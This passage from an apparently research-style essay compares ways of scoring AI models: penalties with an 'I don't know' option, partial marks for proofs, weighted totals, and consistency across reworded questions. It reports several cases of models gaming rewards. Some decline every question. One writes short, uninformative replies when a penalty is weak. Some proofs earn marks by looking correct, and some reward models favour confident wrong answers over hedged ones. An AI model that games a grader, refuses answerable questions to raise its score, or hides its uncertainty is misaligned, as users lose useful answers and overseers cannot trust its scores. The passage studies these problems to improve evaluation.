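They then tested the model on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and told it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Their percentages imply that on 1,000 questions, the original model would give about 204 right answers and 712 wrong ones, and the trained model 180 right and 268 wrong. The trained model would therefore give about 444 fewer wrong answers, but a benchmark that counts only right answers would rank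 it below the original because it would give about 24 fewer of those.

The training did not lower the model's accuracy when it had to answer every question (20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before). When it could decline, most of the answers it gave were still wrong. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it would average about −0.09 points a question, far better than the original model's −0.51 but slightly worse than the 0 it would get by declining every question.

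A model could earn the full reward in this experiment by never answering. The main safeguard was a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model began writing short, uninformative replies.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show how easily a reward for abstaining can reduce right answers as well as wrong ones. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". Under this rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the model is more than 65% likely to be right. Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. Granite-3.3-2B, which had been right 46.8% of the time, ended up declining every question.

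The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are uncertain, but a model that answers nothing is useless regardless of sampling error. Declining every question still improved its reward, since answering them all would have earned about −0.06 points per question. A benchmark that deducts points should also report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, because a modest total can come from a cautious model or from a reckless one that gets more answers right but also more wrong.

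Even if benchmarks reward a model for admitting doubt, other parts of training may discourage it from doing so. All five of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". A language model trained with one of them could learn to hide its doubts.

### Partial marks for proofs

Penalties distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance, but they treat all wrong answers alike. A proof with one small gap is much more useful than one that makes no progress. Ma and colleagues built ProofGrader to mark proofs from 0 to 7, as olympiad judges do. It gives OpenAI's o3 model a reference solution and a marking scheme for the problem, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Its marks differed from experts' marks by 0.93 points on average.

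When a model grades proofs, the choice of model matters most. GPT-4o's scores were off by 2.20 points on average even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Those materials also help. A single run of o3 was off by 1.68 points without them and 0.96 with them. Without them, o3 scored weak proofs too high and strong ones too low, which suggests that it measured partial progress poorly.

One experiment tested whether finer marks are useful by having graders choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts separately marked all 464 proofs out of 7. By the experts' marks, ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. Always choosing the proof the experts marked highest would have averaged 4.62. A right-or-wrong grader can't rank the proofs it accepts, or find the most promising one when it rejects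 them all. But the finer scale doesn't account for the whole improvement, because a grader that used the same scale without a marking scheme or reference solution did much worse than ProofGrader.

Ma and colleagues' comparison of marking with and without a scheme is a better test of whether schemes help than Gonzalez and colleagues' comparison of two rubrics, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated at 0.69 with the experts' when it used a rubric that allowed experts' background knowledge, and at 0.67 when it used a stricter one that penalized relying on advanced theorems without proving them. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions do little to improve a judge. But the experts had marked with the first rubric, so there was no reason to expect the stricter one to bring the judge's marks closer to theirs.

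Averaging partial marks also hides how many proofs are complete. A model that scores 7 and 1 on two problems has the same average as one that scores 4 on both, but only the first has completed a proof. Gonzalez and colleagues found a similar gap in real analysis, where models had high average marks but a lower share of acceptable proofs. Many of the proofs were plausible and well organized but contained a fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. A benchmark can make this difference visible by reporting the share of complete proofs alongside the average.

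A developer who trained a model against ProofGrader would also need to watch for proofs that earn marks by looking correct. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions that ProofGrader had marked unreliably and found that it sometimes gave too much credit to proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure or used impressive techniques, even when a central claim was false. ProofGrader's fine-grained scale also measures only mathematical correctness, not readability, clarity or elegance.

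### One total or several scores?

ProofRank compares style only among correct proofs, which keeps incomplete ones from gaining an advantage. But the style score then depends on which problems a model solves, so a benchmark should also report accuracy. Otherwise, a model that wrote three elegant proofs and failed every other problem could rank first.

Readers often want a single number, and a benchmark can provide one by taking a weighted average. In this invented example, two models have scores out of 100 for correctness and clarity.

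| Model | Correctness | Clarity | Total with 80% weight on correctness | Total with 60% weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 82 | 74 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 79 | 78 |

Model A wins if correctness gets 80% of the weight, and model B wins if it gets 60%. The order changes at about 71%. No experiment could show which weight is right, because the weight reflects how much correctness a particular reader would give up for clarity. Tools such as Autorubric can calculate the total score, but a researcher still has to choose the weight for each criterion.

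A penalty for errors is also a weight, and it can reverse the ranking of real models. In the SimpleQA results without the consistency check, GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and 30% wrong. With no penalty, GPT-5 leads by 12 percentage points. With one point for each right answer and a 3-point penalty for each wrong one, GPT-5 would average −0.83 and Claude −0.53. Claude moves ahead when the penalty exceeds about 0.86 points.

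A combined score also depends on how widely each measure varies. ProofRank's conciseness ratings are much more spread out than its cognitive simplicity ratings, so adding them with equal weights would make conciseness account for nearly all the differences in the total. Putting every measure on the same scale would avoid this, but tiny differences in simplicity would then count as much as large differences in conciseness.

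Reporting separate scores avoids these hidden choices. If one model leads on every score, it wins under any positive weights, so nobody has to agree on them. Otherwise, readers can apply their own weights. Many readers will find it easier to set a minimum than a weight. For instance, they could rule out any model that proves fewer than 85% of the theorems, then choose the one that writes most clearly from the rest. In the invented example, that rule selects model A no matter how clearly model B writes.

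If a benchmark reports too many separate scores, a company can advertise whichever score its model leads on, and a reader faced with a dozen columns may look only at the first. A benchmark with a few scores, each tied to something a reader might want, is probably more useful than one that reports everything its judges can measure.

### Asking again in different words

Most benchmarks test a model on each question once, in one wording. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the share of a question's equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, called the question's accessibility. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the questions, and other models removed any version whose meaning had changed. Human annotators agreed with that screening at least about 97% of the time.

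If a model's accessibility on a question is A, the chance that it succeeds on at least one of five random wordings, and the chance that it succeeds on all five, are:

At least one success = 1 − (1 − A)⁵

Five successes = A⁵

Averaging these over all the questions gives two scores, Access@5 and Reliable@5. Suppose one model always gets the same 60% of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong. Both its scores are 60%. Another model has a 60% chance of being right on each wording of every question. Its average accuracy is the same, but its Access@5 is 99% and its Reliable@5 is only 8%. The second model is better for someone who can try several times and recognize a right answer, but much worse for someone who has to trust whatever answer it gives.

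Faghih and colleagues evaluated more than 20 models on six benchmarks. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, 53% ranked in opposite orders on the two scores. Such swaps are easy to produce when models are nearly tied. With two wordings instead of five, the two scores add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly the same average, the one that leads on the first score must trail on the second. Most of the swaps were small, and only eight pairs had differences on both scores that were larger than two points and statistically clear.

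Some of the differences were large, though. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points better on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points worse on Access@5.

Rewording a question also exposes more inconsistency than repeating it. Qwen3 8B's answers to the same TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording had this effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers tested this way, and the exception involved a model that got almost everything wrong.

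These scores can also reveal side effects that accuracy mostly hides. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 models lowered their MMLU accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, but the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points.

Even a model that is nearly always right on a single try scores lower when it has to be right on every one of several tries. If it has an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt, it will get five in a row right only about 86% of the time. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

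Nobody has yet applied these scores to ProofRank's measures of style. Doing so would be expensive, because five wordings of each of its 382 problems would produce 1,910 proofs per model, and each proof would have to pass the correctness filter before a judge could compare it with others. Testing a random sample of the problems would be a sensible start.

### Matching the score to the reader

A student who asks for a proof by induction will usually ask once, in their own words, and may not notice a mistake. The most useful score for that student is the share of problems on which a model gives a valid proof by the requested method in every wording tried. A heavy penalty for false proofs also makes sense, because a student is better off hearing "I don't know" than learning a bad argument. Clarity should then decide between models that do well on both counts. Students or their teachers should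 judge clarity, since people with olympiad experience may find very different proofs easy to follow.

A research mathematician may be able to run a model a hundred times and need only one success. If Lean can check each attempt, failures waste little more than computing time, and Access@k is the right kind of score, with k set to the number of attempts the researcher can run. If a person has to check them, the benchmark should penalize errors heavily and give more credit for admitting failure. Partial marks are also more valuable to a mathematician than to a student, because an expert may be able to repair a proof that scores 5 out of 7.

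Someone forecasting AI progress needs scores that are comparable from year to year. Right-or-wrong marking on a fixed set of questions suits this best, because a new LLM judge or a change in scoring weights can raise scores even when the models have not improved. Reporting Access@k and Reliable@k separately would also help. A model's Access@k is always at least as high as its Reliable@k, and the gap between them shows how much of its ability is still inconsistent.

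To forecast when employers could use a model's work without checking it, a forecaster also needs people to review a sample of each new model's work, because maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed its tests. The same reviewers should mark some older work each time, without knowing which model produced it, so that a change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in the models.
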